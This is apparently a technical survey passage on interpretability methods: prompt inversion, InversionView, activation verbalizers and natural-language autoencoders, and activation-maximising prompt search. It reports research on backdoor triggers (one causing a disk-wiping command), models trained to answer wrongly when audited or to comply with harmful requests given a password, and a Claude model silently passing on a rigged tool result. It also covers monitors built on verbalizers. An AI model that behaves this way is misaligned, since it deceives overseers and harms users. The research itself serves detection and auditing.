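Training pushes an inverter towards P(prompt | output), the posterior from Bayes' rule, with its training prompts as the prior. When the output doesn't determine part of the prompt, the inverter fills in something plausible. This makes its guess more accurate if the real prompt resembles the training prompts and less accurate otherwise. Skapars and colleagues trained similar inverters on 25 tokens of output text. Trained and tested on children's stories, the inverter recovered 29.4% of inputs exactly.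 With random strings, which have no patterns to learn, it recovered 0.5%. SODA, which uses no prior, recovered 3.6% of random strings from the same amount of text. A trained inverter is least reliable on strange prompts, which may well be what an auditor looking into a strange incident is dealing with. It also doesn't check its guess by running the target model on it, as SODA does.

Users can sometimes recover a model's next-token probabilities even when the interface returns only text. Some interfaces let users add a bias to any token's logit. If "Rome" has a logit of 2 and "Italy" has a logit of 1, "Italy" becomes the top choice once its bias exceeds 1. Morris and colleagues find this threshold for every token by binary search, which gives them the full distribution. The method requires querying the model repeatedly with the same hidden prompt, so it doesn't work for someone who has only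 a saved output.

### Using more than one step of output

Morris and colleagues used the probabilities for only one output token, because each further token adds another list of probabilities as long as the vocabulary. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) shortened these lists without losing information. Their method is called PILS, for prompt inversion from logprob sequences.

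Leaving out the constants b, the logit of token i is eᵢ·h, where eᵢ is that token's row in E. Its log-probability is

log pᵢ = eᵢ·h − log Z,

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since Z is the same for every token, it cancels when one subtracts the log-probability of a fixed reference token:

log pᵢ − log p_ref = (eᵢ − e_ref)·h.

In the first example, with probabilities of 0.67 for "Rome" and 0.09 for "Paris", log 0.67 − log 0.09 gives the difference between their logits, which is 2. Each such difference is one linear equation in the entries of h. If h has D entries, D independent equations determine it, so D + 1 log-probabilities contain all the information in the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that is about 4,600 numbers instead of 100,277. In practice some of the equations are nearly redundant, so Nazir and colleagues use 100 extra tokens. Someone who doesn't know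 E can recover h only up to an unknown linear transformation, but that is enough here because the inverter can be trained on the transformed version.

With one output token, PILS recovered 24.3% of prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, about the same as the earlier inverter. An inverter trained on 16 tokens recovered 40.5%, and one trained on 32 and tested on 64 recovered 51.1%. On programming prompts unlike those in its training set, the best version recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the previous best method. The rate was only 13% on prompts from a set of conversations about helpfulness and harm.

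More output makes the prompt easier to recover because the target model uses different parts of the prompt at different times. In one example, the inverter could identify "afraid" in the prompt only once the target had produced the related word "fear". It could also recover "felt" when the target produced "have", so the effect isn't just repetition.

A PILS inverter also works less well on models other than the one it was trained on. Nazir and colleagues trained an inverter on Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on the 13B version. Its token F1, which combines the share of proposed tokens that are correct with the share of true tokens recovered, fell from 84 to 47. On Mistral 7B it scored 38, while an inverter that used only text scored 61.

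### Predicting the prompt in reverse

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) say in *PTP* that that text-only inverter needs about 64 responses to the same prompt. Their own method, previous-token prediction, trains a language model to write backwards and uses a single response and no logits.

They have the target generate a 256-token text starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary. They reverse the token order of these texts and train a new model on them from scratch, so that it learns to predict which token came before. Then they fine-tune it on 400 real prompts with the target's responses. If a prompt consists of tokens a, b, c and the response of d, e, the training sequence is e, d, c, b, a. To invert a new response, they feed it in backwards, let the new model continue, and reverse the continuation.

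Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match score of 64.8 and a token F1 of 63.6 for PTP on 100 test prompts for Qwen3-0.6B Chat. The exact-match score can't be the percentage of prompts recovered perfectly, because each perfect recovery has an F1 of 100 and the average F1 would then be at least 64.8. It therefore isn't comparable with the exact-recovery rates of SODA or PILS. PTP's token F1 was far higher than that of the earlier text-only inverter, which scored 21 when trained on responses from the same model. The earlier inverter scored slightly higher on similarity of meaning, 89 against 86. PTP's token F1 dropped to 12 on responses from Llama 2 7B Chat, which has a different vocabulary.

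PTP can also sample several prompts for one response. For a response about researching competitors' prices, one of seven samples matched the original question word for word. The other six were related questions, and the response alone doesn't show which of the seven is the original.

Suhail and colleagues also test whether a reconstructed prompt leads the target model to a similar response. This standard is looser and can mislead. In one example, the original question was whether it is appropriate to coordinate pricing with competitors. The reconstruction was a muddled question about easing market difficulties when a product is "double-crossing a new venture with a supplier". They consider the two responses closely aligned because both discuss competition and pricing. But an auditor who relied on the reconstruction would not learn that the user had asked about price coordination, which is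 illegal in many places.

### What a recovered prompt is worth to an auditor

Skapars and colleagues intend these methods for auditors, although attackers could also use them to expose private prompts. Suppose someone claims that a company's model produced a harmful text. If the auditor has the logits and SODA finds an input that reproduces them, the model very probably produced the text from that input. If the auditor has only the text, a matching input shows that the model can produce that text, but doesn't establish what the accuser typed.

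A failed search is harder to interpret. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 steps, and Skapars and colleagues infer that if it finds nothing, one can be 90% confident that no four-token input produced the output. But the 90% is the chance of finding such an input if it exists. If the auditor initially put the probability of a four-token input at 50%, the failed search reduces it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the auditor initially put it at 90%, it is still 0.09/(0.09 + 0.1), or about 47%, after the search fails.

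SODA was most clearly useful for explaining behaviour in a test on a version of Pythia-1.4B in which the organisers of a 2023 competition had planted secret triggers. Given the logits of the triggered outputs, SODA recovered six of the triggers exactly as they were used in training, each in under 1,000 steps. One was "older filter then brands external", which makes the model write a command that overwrites a disk with random data. The recovered phrase is evidence of tampering with the training data, whereas an auditor who sees only the command might suspect a malicious user or a random error.

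The phrase doesn't explain how the model gets from those five words to the command. SODA uses its gradients, which pass through every layer, only to improve its guess, and it uses only the logits to decide whether to accept it. The auditor has to run the model forwards on the recovered prompt and intervene to find out which attention heads detect the trigger, or whether all five words are necessary.

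## Reading a hidden state through the inputs that would produce it

SipIt and SODA search for the one prompt that a model received, but knowing that prompt doesn't show which parts of it a particular hidden state passes on to later layers. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) instead collect many inputs that produce nearly the same hidden state and look at what those inputs have in common. Suppose sentences about John, such as "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", produce nearly the same state, while sentences about anyone else produce a very different one. The state then contains the information that the subject is John, and little else.

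### The ε-preimage

The exact preimage of a hidden state is no use for this. By the injectivity theorem it almost surely contains a single prompt, and a single prompt has nothing to be compared with. Huang and colleagues therefore accept every input whose state is close enough to the observed one. They call this set the ε-preimage:

B(z) = {x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}.

Here z is the observed state, f(x) is the state that the same part of the model computes for input x, D is a measure of distance, and ε is the threshold. X is the set of inputs under consideration, such as all sums of two three-digit numbers. In most of the experiments, D is the straight-line distance divided by the length of z, and ε is 0.1, so an input qualifies if the distance between its state and z is at most 10% of the length of z. The method also works on the output of a single attention head, before the model adds it to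 the hidden state.

The method uses a threshold because later parts of the model can pick up a large difference between two states more easily than a tiny one. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to add and looked at its state at the plus sign in "982+347". No two inputs gave states at the plus sign more than 0.0184 apart. At a threshold of 0.1 every input qualifies, so by this standard the state contains no information. When Huang and colleagues replaced the state with its average over the test set, the model's predictions barely changed. The inputs with the closest states did all begin with 98, as if the state stored those two digits, and an exact inversion method could still recover the digits from these tiny differences.

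### Sampling with a trained decoder

There are usually too many possible inputs to test one by one, so Huang and colleagues train a second model, a decoder, to propose them. The decoder takes a hidden state and a label for the part of the target model it came from, and writes an input token by token. They train it on pairs of hidden states and the inputs that produced them, using 100 million pairs for the counting task below.

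This training pushes the decoder towards the exact original input, but the method needs a variety of inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore sample at a higher temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, and sometimes add random noise to the state before giving it to the decoder. They then run the target model on every sample and measure how far the resulting state is from the observed one. They also keep some samples whose distance exceeds the threshold, because these show which changes the state is sensitive to.

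The distance check guarantees what they call correctness: every sample counted as part of the ε-preimage belongs there. It doesn't guarantee completeness, which would require the samples to represent the whole set. Missing samples make a state look more informative than it is. For example, a state might contain only the number of times a letter occurs, while the decoder happens to write all its examples with the letter g. All the samples would pass the check, and an investigator would conclude that the state also records which letter it is.

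Huang and colleagues could test completeness directly on the addition task. For each of eight hidden states, they calculated the decoder's probability for all 810,000 possible sums. None of the inputs close to the original had a disproportionately low probability, so the decoder was not leaving out whole groups of them. Ordinary text has too many possible inputs to list, so researchers have to write inputs that contradict the hypothesis and check that they fall outside the threshold. In these experiments, they always did.

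### Counting letters

The clearest example is a two-layer model with one attention head per layer. Huang and colleagues trained it on strings such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8", where the number after the colon is how many times the letter after the bar appears before the bar. The model gets 99.5% of new strings right.

In the first layer, the position of the letter after the bar attends to earlier copies of the same letter. Huang and colleagues took a string with three g's and sampled strings from the state at that position just before the layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. All the samples within the threshold had g after the bar, but some contained three g's and others four, and two of the strings with four were closer to the original than one of the strings with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's were within the threshold. The MLP had moved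 the states for different counts further apart. In another example, with seven a's, strings with eight a's were about 0.065 from the original before the MLP, well inside the threshold. After the MLP, the nearest one shown was 0.158 away.

In the second layer, the colon attends to the letter after the bar and copies information from it. The samples at the colon still had a count of three, but now the letter could be c or m instead of g. The model needs the letter to count, but once it has the count, the letter no longer matters for the answer, and most of the information about it is lost.

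| Hidden state | Shared by the samples | Free to vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter after the bar, before the first MLP | The letter g and a count of roughly three | The exact count, the other letters, the order |
| Letter after the bar, after the first MLP | The letter g and a count of exactly three | The other letters, the order |
| Colon, after attention in the second layer | A count of three | The counted letter too |

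A recovered prompt would have been the same string of g's in all three rows.

So far this is a hypothesis about what the states contain. To test whether the model uses this information, Huang and colleagues changed one character before the bar to alter the count, ran the model on the new string, and patched the resulting head outputs into the original run. They measured how far this moved the logits from the old count towards the new one. Patching either the first-layer head at the letter after the bar or the second-layer head at the colon accounted for the whole effect, and adding the other patch made almost no difference. This is what we would expect if the count travels along a single route from the letter to the colon, since a second intervention on the same route would add little.

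A second patching experiment showed that this account was incomplete. The altered string could now differ from the original in any way, including its length, and information about position also turned out to affect the answer. Long strings tend to contain more copies of a letter, and the model uses length as a rough clue alongside its exact count. The samples at the colon fit this, since their lengths were similar to the original's. The first experiment could not have detected the effect of length because it changed only a single character, which kept the length the same.

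No single method could have supplied all the evidence for the final explanation. The attention weights showed which positions each head reads from. Together with patching, they link the earlier g's to the answer, but they don't show whether the link carries the letter's identity, its positions or its count. The samples from the backward step showed which of these it carries. But they would have looked the same if later layers had ignored the count, and only patching, which runs the model forward, could rule this out.

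### A missing carry

The addition model has two layers with four heads each, and it answers 98% of new sums correctly. Huang and colleagues examined the states at the equals sign to see how the model produces the first digit of the answer. In one example, the hundreds digits of the two numbers were 6 and 8. For one head, every sample within the threshold had a 6 and an 8 in the hundreds places, in either order, and the other digits varied freely. Two more heads also encoded hundreds digits. The fourth encoded the tens digits, which determine whether to carry a 1 into the hundreds.

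No head consistently supplied the ones digits. This matters only when the tens digits add up to nine. In 257 + 148, the tens digits make nine, so nothing seems to carry into the hundreds and the answer seems to start with 3. But 7 + 8 carries a 1 into the tens, which makes ten, and the right answer is 405. If this explanation is right, the model should go wrong only on sums whose tens digits add up to nine, and Huang and colleagues found that all its mistakes were on such sums.

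The error rates also fit this explanation. The tens digits add up to nine in a tenth of all sums, and the model got about 80% of those right. The 20% it got wrong amount to 2% of all sums, which matches its overall error rate. But guessing would get only 50% right, so the model must get some information about the ones digits. The samples occasionally showed blurred traces of these digits in two of the second-layer heads.

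The heads usually represent two digits separately, even though addition needs only their sum. The samples revealed an exception that the researchers would have been unlikely to look for. When the tens digits added up to nine, the samples from some states included 7 and 2, 6 and 3, and 5 and 4, so those states contained the sum but not the individual digits. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model groups these cases together because they need special treatment. To find this with a probe, someone would have had to think of the hypothesis first and train a probe for it.

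Activation patching supported the proposed routes for all the answer digits. The most important component that Huang and colleagues left out of their diagrams accounted for only 5.9% of the effect in its experiment.

### Names and facts in GPT-2

These two models were tiny, and their inputs followed strict rules. Huang and colleagues then tried the method on GPT-2 small, a model trained on ordinary text, using a task that others had already explained. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues had traced this to 26 attention heads and worked out their functions through purpose-built experiments. For one group of heads, they designed prompts to separate two signals, the repeated name and the position where it first appears. InversionView separated them more directly. In the samples for one of these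 heads, the names changed freely but the repeated name always came before the other one, so that head carries the order and not the name.

InversionView's results matched the earlier account for 23 of the 26 heads, though this was not a blind test because Wang and colleagues had already published their findings. Based on where the heads attend, Wang and colleagues had guessed that two of the other three heads copy the position of a repeated name. The samples suggest that they copy the name itself.

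For the third head, the samples had almost nothing in common beyond what all the training sentences share. The head may still have a function, such as detecting the structure of those sentences. The samples couldn't reveal this, because Huang and colleagues trained the decoder only on sentences with that structure, so every sample will have it. A shared property is evidence about a state only if the decoder could have produced inputs without that property.

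The largest model Huang and colleagues tried was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They had it complete statements such as "LGA 775 is created by" (the answer is Intel). They examined only 25 of its 1,200 attention heads, all in the upper half of the model, because each additional head makes decoding harder. The decoder had to be much bigger, and they built it from GPT-2 Medium. The sampled inputs sometimes had a fact about the subject in common rather than a word, and could sometimes be used to predict that the model would fail. Huang and colleagues present this as a sign that the method produces readable results at that scale, but do not explain how the model recalls facts.

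### How the result depends on ε and the distance

The investigator chooses the threshold ε, and different choices give different readings. Take one head's output at the equals sign in 550 + 737. With a threshold below 0.009, the matching sums all have a first number starting with 5 and a second starting with 7. Slightly above 0.009, sums with the 5 and the 7 swapped also match, so the reading no longer specifies their order. At 0.1, the usual setting, some sums with a 5 and a 6 match too. Huang and colleagues argue that these readings don't conflict, because they describe the same arrangement of states in more or less detail. They are right, but this doesn't show which level of detail the next layer uses. They also adjust the threshold until the samples form a coherent concept, which could make a state look tidier than it is. This is another reason the patching experiments matter.

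The distance measure raises a similar problem. For the names task, Huang and colleagues used cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Straight-line distance led to the same conclusions, but only after they raised the threshold to 0.4. Both measures also give every direction in the state equal weight. A later head might read only a few directions, so a small difference along those could change its output substantially, while a large difference along others would have no effect on it.

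The work is also slow, because a person has to read samples from dozens of inputs for each part of the model. Huang and colleagues gave some samples from the addition model to Claude 3, which picked out the main information in almost every case but made some mistakes. For a large model, another method would first have to narrow the search to a manageable number of components.

### Training a model to answer questions about states

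Several later tools skip the samples and describe the hidden state directly. In the simplest, Patchscopes, the researcher inserts a hidden state from the target model into a second model, called a verbalizer, in the middle of a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and lets the verbalizer finish the sentence. The verbalizer can be a copy of the target, in which case it needs no extra training.

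Training makes the verbalizer more accurate. *LatentQA* fine-tunes a language model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states. To get training data, researchers run the target model on a text whose relevant content they know, such as a set of instructions, and save the hidden states. They then give the verbalizer these states instead of the text, ask it a question about the text, and train it to give the known answer. Karvonen and colleagues call models of this kind activation oracles, and found that they answer better if they are first trained to reconstruct the surrounding text from a state.

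Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can answer themselves, and most of these are about the text. They want to learn how the target model has interpreted the text, so they have to hope that an oracle trained on questions about the text will also be right about the target's interpretation. An oracle that has practiced reconstructing text may instead recover the input and then answer from its own knowledge.

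### Testing for privileged information

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether tools that describe hidden states in words convey privileged information, meaning information that someone can get from the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the training method from *LatentQA*, on six sets of factual questions from earlier evaluations of such tools. A typical question asks for the currency of a country named in the input. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, without any hidden states.

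| Method | What it receives | Accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIT | Hidden states at all positions of one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | One hidden state | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary prompting | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither tool did better on average than a model that simply read the text. A good score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a tool does more than read the text, though the result doesn't prove that either tool was doing that.

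To see whether the states preserve enough of the text for this, Li and colleagues trained an inverter on 8.8 million passages and used it to reconstruct the inputs from the states of layer 15. Ordinary Llama, given the reconstructed text, had an average accuracy of 0.64 across the six sets, compared with 0.61 for LIT on the same layer. Answering from the reconstructed text alone can therefore match LIT. With a single state the reconstruction was poorer, and the answers were worse than those of Patchscopes on three of the six sets. But Patchscopes had an advantage, because it produced one output for each layer of the verbalizer and was marked correct if any of them contained the answer.

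Li and colleagues then designed a test that can't be answered from the text alone. They created biographies of fictional people, with details such as each person's country and favourite food, and fine-tuned the target model on them. They never gave the verbalizer the biographies, so it could get the details only from the target's states.

In the first version, the details fitted the stereotypes associated with each name, and LIT got the country right 72% of the time. In the second, Li and colleagues shuffled the details among the people, and LIT's accuracy on the country fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so they seem to have been based on the names. In the third version, both the names and the details were invented words, and neither tool got any answers right on the six topics, although the target had learned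 the facts.

A score of zero could also mean that the facts were not in the states. Li and colleagues used states from the first 15 layers, and a model might retrieve some facts only in later layers. But they also ran the reverse experiment, in which the verbalizer had been trained on facts about the invented people and the target had not. A faithful translation would score zero, because the target's states held no facts about these people. Patchscopes scored between 0.24 and 0.50, depending on the topic, and LIT between 0.12 and 0.45. Some answers may have been correct by chance, since each topic had at most ten possible answers. But the target had never been trained on those answers, so even the chance ones must have come from the verbalizer.

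These results mean that a correct description is not enough to show that it came from the target's hidden state. They cover two tools and models with 8 billion parameters, so a better-trained verbalizer on a larger model might still report privileged information.

### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train a verbalizer without known answers. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from the target. The verbalizer takes a hidden state h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a short explanation of it. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from, reads the explanation and tries to produce h again. Writing ĥ for its attempt, training minimises

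‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several explanations of the same state, and training makes the ones that lead to a closer reconstruction more likely.

Nothing in this objective requires the explanation to be readable or true. Two untrained copies would write nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each state. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from that style. They report the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

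1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average hidden state. It is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the average and 1 for a perfect one. The summaries alone gave 0.3–0.4, and the full training raised this to 0.6–0.8 for three Claude models. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30% of what it would be if one guessed the average every time.

The explanations have led to discoveries that other methods confirmed. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. The explanations kept mentioning that language long before the model wrote any of it. This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and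 Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and was reusing it. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited explanations to change the model's hidden state. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the explanation at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. They changed the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the hidden state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. That is evidence that the state affects the rhyme, but adding "mouse" to the state may simply make the model more likely to write that word. They avoided this problem in a second experiment.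 The model was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions implied a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd numbers much more common.

The explanations also contain many false statements about the text, and these don't become less frequent with training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the passage never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several token positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for their themes and check them with other methods.

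The training objective may partly explain these errors. Anthropic's plain-language introduction to the method, *natural language autoencoders*, defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that such an explanation can identify the state without describing it correctly. The name of the wrong Korean source still indicates to the reconstructor that the passage is about Korean history. One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiments fits this objection. Deleting true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the topic damaged it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Related falsehoods can therefore increase the verbalizer's reward.

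The check is also weaker than InversionView's. An InversionView sample is an ordinary input, so anyone can run the unmodified target on it and measure the distance. This isn't possible with an NLA explanation, which isn't an input to the target, so the only built-in test uses a reconstructor trained on the same verbalizer's explanations.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward experiment shows a causal link between the state and the choice of number. But they argue that the state could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, because all three would respond to the edit in the same way. The same applies to the finding that NLA explanations mention testing more often when Claude is in a safety test than in ordinary use, since a state that depended only on how artificial the prompt looked would produce the same result.

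Like the earlier tools, an NLA could be reconstructing the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably score highly on all five of their numerical tests. A stricter test needs a fact that isn't written in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses twelve models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without using it. NLAs made for the original models named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. This is better evidence that they use the state, although the hints in the text might be enough to guess the word. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues subtracted the original model's states from the fine-tuned model's and had the NLA describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for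 most of the models they tried. If both models are given the same text, the subtraction should remove much of what comes from the text and leave what the fine-tuning added.

Developers increasingly need such tools because a model's written reasoning covers less and less of what it does. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn hidden states into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

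## Searching for prompts that excite a feature or reproduce an output

InversionView starts from a hidden state that the model has already computed for some input. To learn what a neuron, a single unit inside an MLP, responds to in general, an investigator can instead search for text that activates it as strongly as possible. Vision researchers have long done this with images, using a method called feature visualisation. They start from random noise and use gradients to adjust the pixels until the resulting picture strongly activates a chosen unit. Text is harder because one token can't change gradually into another. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) addresses this by introducing evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which searches for strongly activating text that also reads fairly fluently.

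A similar search can start from a model's outputs and look for any prompt that makes them likely. It often finds gibberish that has nearly the same effect as a normal sentence. In both cases, anyone can check that the prompt has the intended effect by running the model forwards on it, but it is much harder to tell whether the prompt produces that effect in the same way as ordinary text.

### How EPO searches

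The target f(t) can be a neuron's activation on a prompt t, the logit of a token, or the extent to which a hidden state points in a chosen direction. EPO looks for the prompt that maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λ × C(t).

C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average of −log P(token | earlier tokens) under a language model. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. The number λ sets the weight given to fluency.

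The best λ varies between neurons, so EPO keeps eight prompts and scores them with eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In the experiments, each prompt starts as 12 random tokens. Each step then works as follows.

1. EPO represents each token as a one-hot vector, as SODA does, and computes the gradient of L with respect to it. This gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary. If the current token has slope g_a and another has slope g_b, swapping them should change L by roughly g_b − g_a. EPO shortlists the 512 tokens with the highest slopes at each position.
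2. It makes 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, it picks a position at random and replaces the token there with one from the shortlist.
3. It runs the model on all 256 new prompts to get their actual activations and cross-entropies.
4. For each λ, it keeps the prompt with the highest L. The same prompt can win more than once.

EPO repeats this 300 times. Every 30 steps it discards all but one prompt and continues from that one, which helps it escape local optima. With a single prompt and λ = 0, it is the same as greedy coordinate gradient. A search takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

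The eight winners form a trade-off curve between activation and fluency. For example, one neuron in Pythia-12B has an activation of 7.34 on a fairly fluent prompt with a cross-entropy of 3.48, and 10.16 on a garbled one with a cross-entropy of 8.16. The garbled prompt wins by 9.34 to 6.99 when λ is 0.1, but the fluent prompt wins by 3.86 to 2.00 when λ is 1. The investigator sees both prompts and can decide afterwards how much fluency to give up for higher activation.

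Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that make "dog" the next token, and excluded any prompt that contained the word. The table gives fluency as perplexity, which is e raised to the cross-entropy.

| Prompt | Logit of "dog" minus the highest other logit | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a" | −1.58 | 72 |
| "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 |
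| "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 |
| A garbled string that begins "canine reading Bh" | 4.62 | 18,840 |

Thompson and colleagues treat a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below about 400, as within the normal range for 12-token stretches of The Pile. The first three prompts all fall within this range, although people would be unlikely to write any of them. "Fluent" here means only that the text isn't wildly improbable.

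### What the strongest dataset examples miss

The usual way to learn what a neuron does is to run the model on a large amount of text and read the passages that activate the neuron most. Thompson and colleagues compared this approach with EPO on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. They ran EPO 60 times and collected the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of The Pile.

The neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo", much of which a dataset would also show. Searching with EPO also showed that the neuron responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", and to combinations such as "ie for example" that people hardly ever write. Some of these combinations activated it especially strongly, which suggests that it detects several phrases separately and adds up the results. Ordinary text rarely contains two of these phrases side by side, so it provides little evidence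 about their combined effect. Even among prompts with a normal cross-entropy of about 4, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the dataset did.

The strongest prompts can still mislead about the neuron's usual role. Above an activation of 5, it responds almost only to phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produce activations up to 5. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and a search for the maximum activation tends to find only one of them. Another neuron, in layer 3, was hard to interpret even from its strongest prompts, which included words like "modules" and "subsystem", list items such as "1:", and "depending".

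The outcome also depends on luck. Across the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A single EPO run might have produced a prompt from the range where the neuron responds to many different things.

Thompson and colleagues then chose random directions in the hidden state and searched for text that pushed the state along them. EPO found such text for every layer they tried. Without a limit on cross-entropy, its text pushed the state further than any text in 100 million tokens of The Pile. With a limit of 6, the dataset examples pushed it slightly further than EPO's text did. EPO therefore helps mainly by exploring unusual text. Since EPO can find strongly activating prompts even for random directions, finding one is no evidence that a direction represents anything.

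### Searching for sparse-autoencoder features

Features from a sparse autoencoder should be easier to interpret than neurons because they are less often polysemantic. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests prompt search on 205 such features, 500 short stories and 10 models with hidden triggers. It also introduces two versions of EPO that can change several tokens at once. EPO-Assist periodically has GPT-4o write new prompts based on the best ones so far. EPO-Inpainting freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a random selection of others, and has a second language model replace the rest.

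Standard EPO activated 95.1% of the features more strongly than the best dataset example did, and EPO-Inpainting did so for 96.9%. These figures cover only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The upper limit is generous, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. EPO also produced a higher activation than GPT-4o working alone on 97.3% of the features, even though GPT-4o had the dataset examples and a description of each feature.

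Some prompts failed because the feature's description was misleading. One feature in Neuronpedia, a public database of features, responds mostly to the number "1", but its automatic description was misleading. GPT-4o wrote prompts based on that description, and they barely activated the feature. The EPO methods, which don't use the description, found prompts that activated it strongly. For another feature, the dataset examples were mostly about recent celebrities. EPO found prompts mentioning famous people from the past that produced stronger activations, so the feature is broader than the examples suggest.

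The stories show what can go wrong when the target is an output. In one of them, a politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economists find it to be either "rash" or "sound". The task was to rewrite a sentence in the middle so that "rash" became more likely. EPO wrote a nearly meaningless sentence that mentioned shingles, fever and headache, rather than the expected sentence about how carelessly the politician had prepared. This made "rash" more likely by bringing in the word's medical meaning. An investigator who saw only the score would count the rewrite as a success, but it reveals nothing about what leads the model to predict "rash" in the sense of reckless.

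Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a hidden trigger: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They then used EPO to search for text that made wrong answers more likely. It found the one-word trigger in 5.1% of cases and never found the longer ones, probably because a partial trigger has no effect and so doesn't improve the search's score. In other models, trained to comply with harmful requests when given a password, EPO sometimes got the model to comply without the password, for example by changing the question. SODA recovered triggers far more reliably, but it was given the exact logits of a triggered output to match.

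EPO did better with an internal target. One model was trained to give wrong answers whenever a system log indicated that someone was auditing it. Graham and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect such logs in the model's hidden states, then used EPO to search for text that activated the probe. The resulting prompts made the model give wrong answers nearly every time, and they resembled the real trigger much more closely. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an investigator wouldn't have if the trigger were unknown.

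### Whether people recognise the feature

A prompt that strongly activates a feature is useful only if a person can tell from it what the feature represents. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) built a search method that finds stronger activations than EPO does, then used human raters to test whether people could identify features from such prompts.

ADAPT first grows prompts one token at a time from likely continuations, keeping the best. It then alternates at random between token swaps based on gradients and swaps based on the model's predictions. The prompts are split into three groups that don't compete, so the whole search can't collapse into small variations on one prompt. On 486 features from Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT found a higher activation than greedy coordinate gradient for 70.4% and a higher activation than EPO for 78.6%.

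Cardoso and colleagues used prediction-based swaps because the gradients were less helpful than the method assumes. Among the candidates on the gradient shortlist, high-ranked swaps were about as likely as low-ranked ones to improve the activation at all, although the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. The final activation also depended on the starting prompt and on chance. Across runs of greedy coordinate gradient from the same prompt, it typically varied by 20% of the strongest activation in the dataset.

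In this comparison, greedy coordinate gradient beat EPO on 63.2% of the features, whereas in ContextBench EPO won on 92.4%. The results probably differ mainly because ContextBench excluded very disfluent prompts, including most of those greedy coordinate gradient produced, while Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency. They also ran greedy coordinate gradient on six prompts independently.

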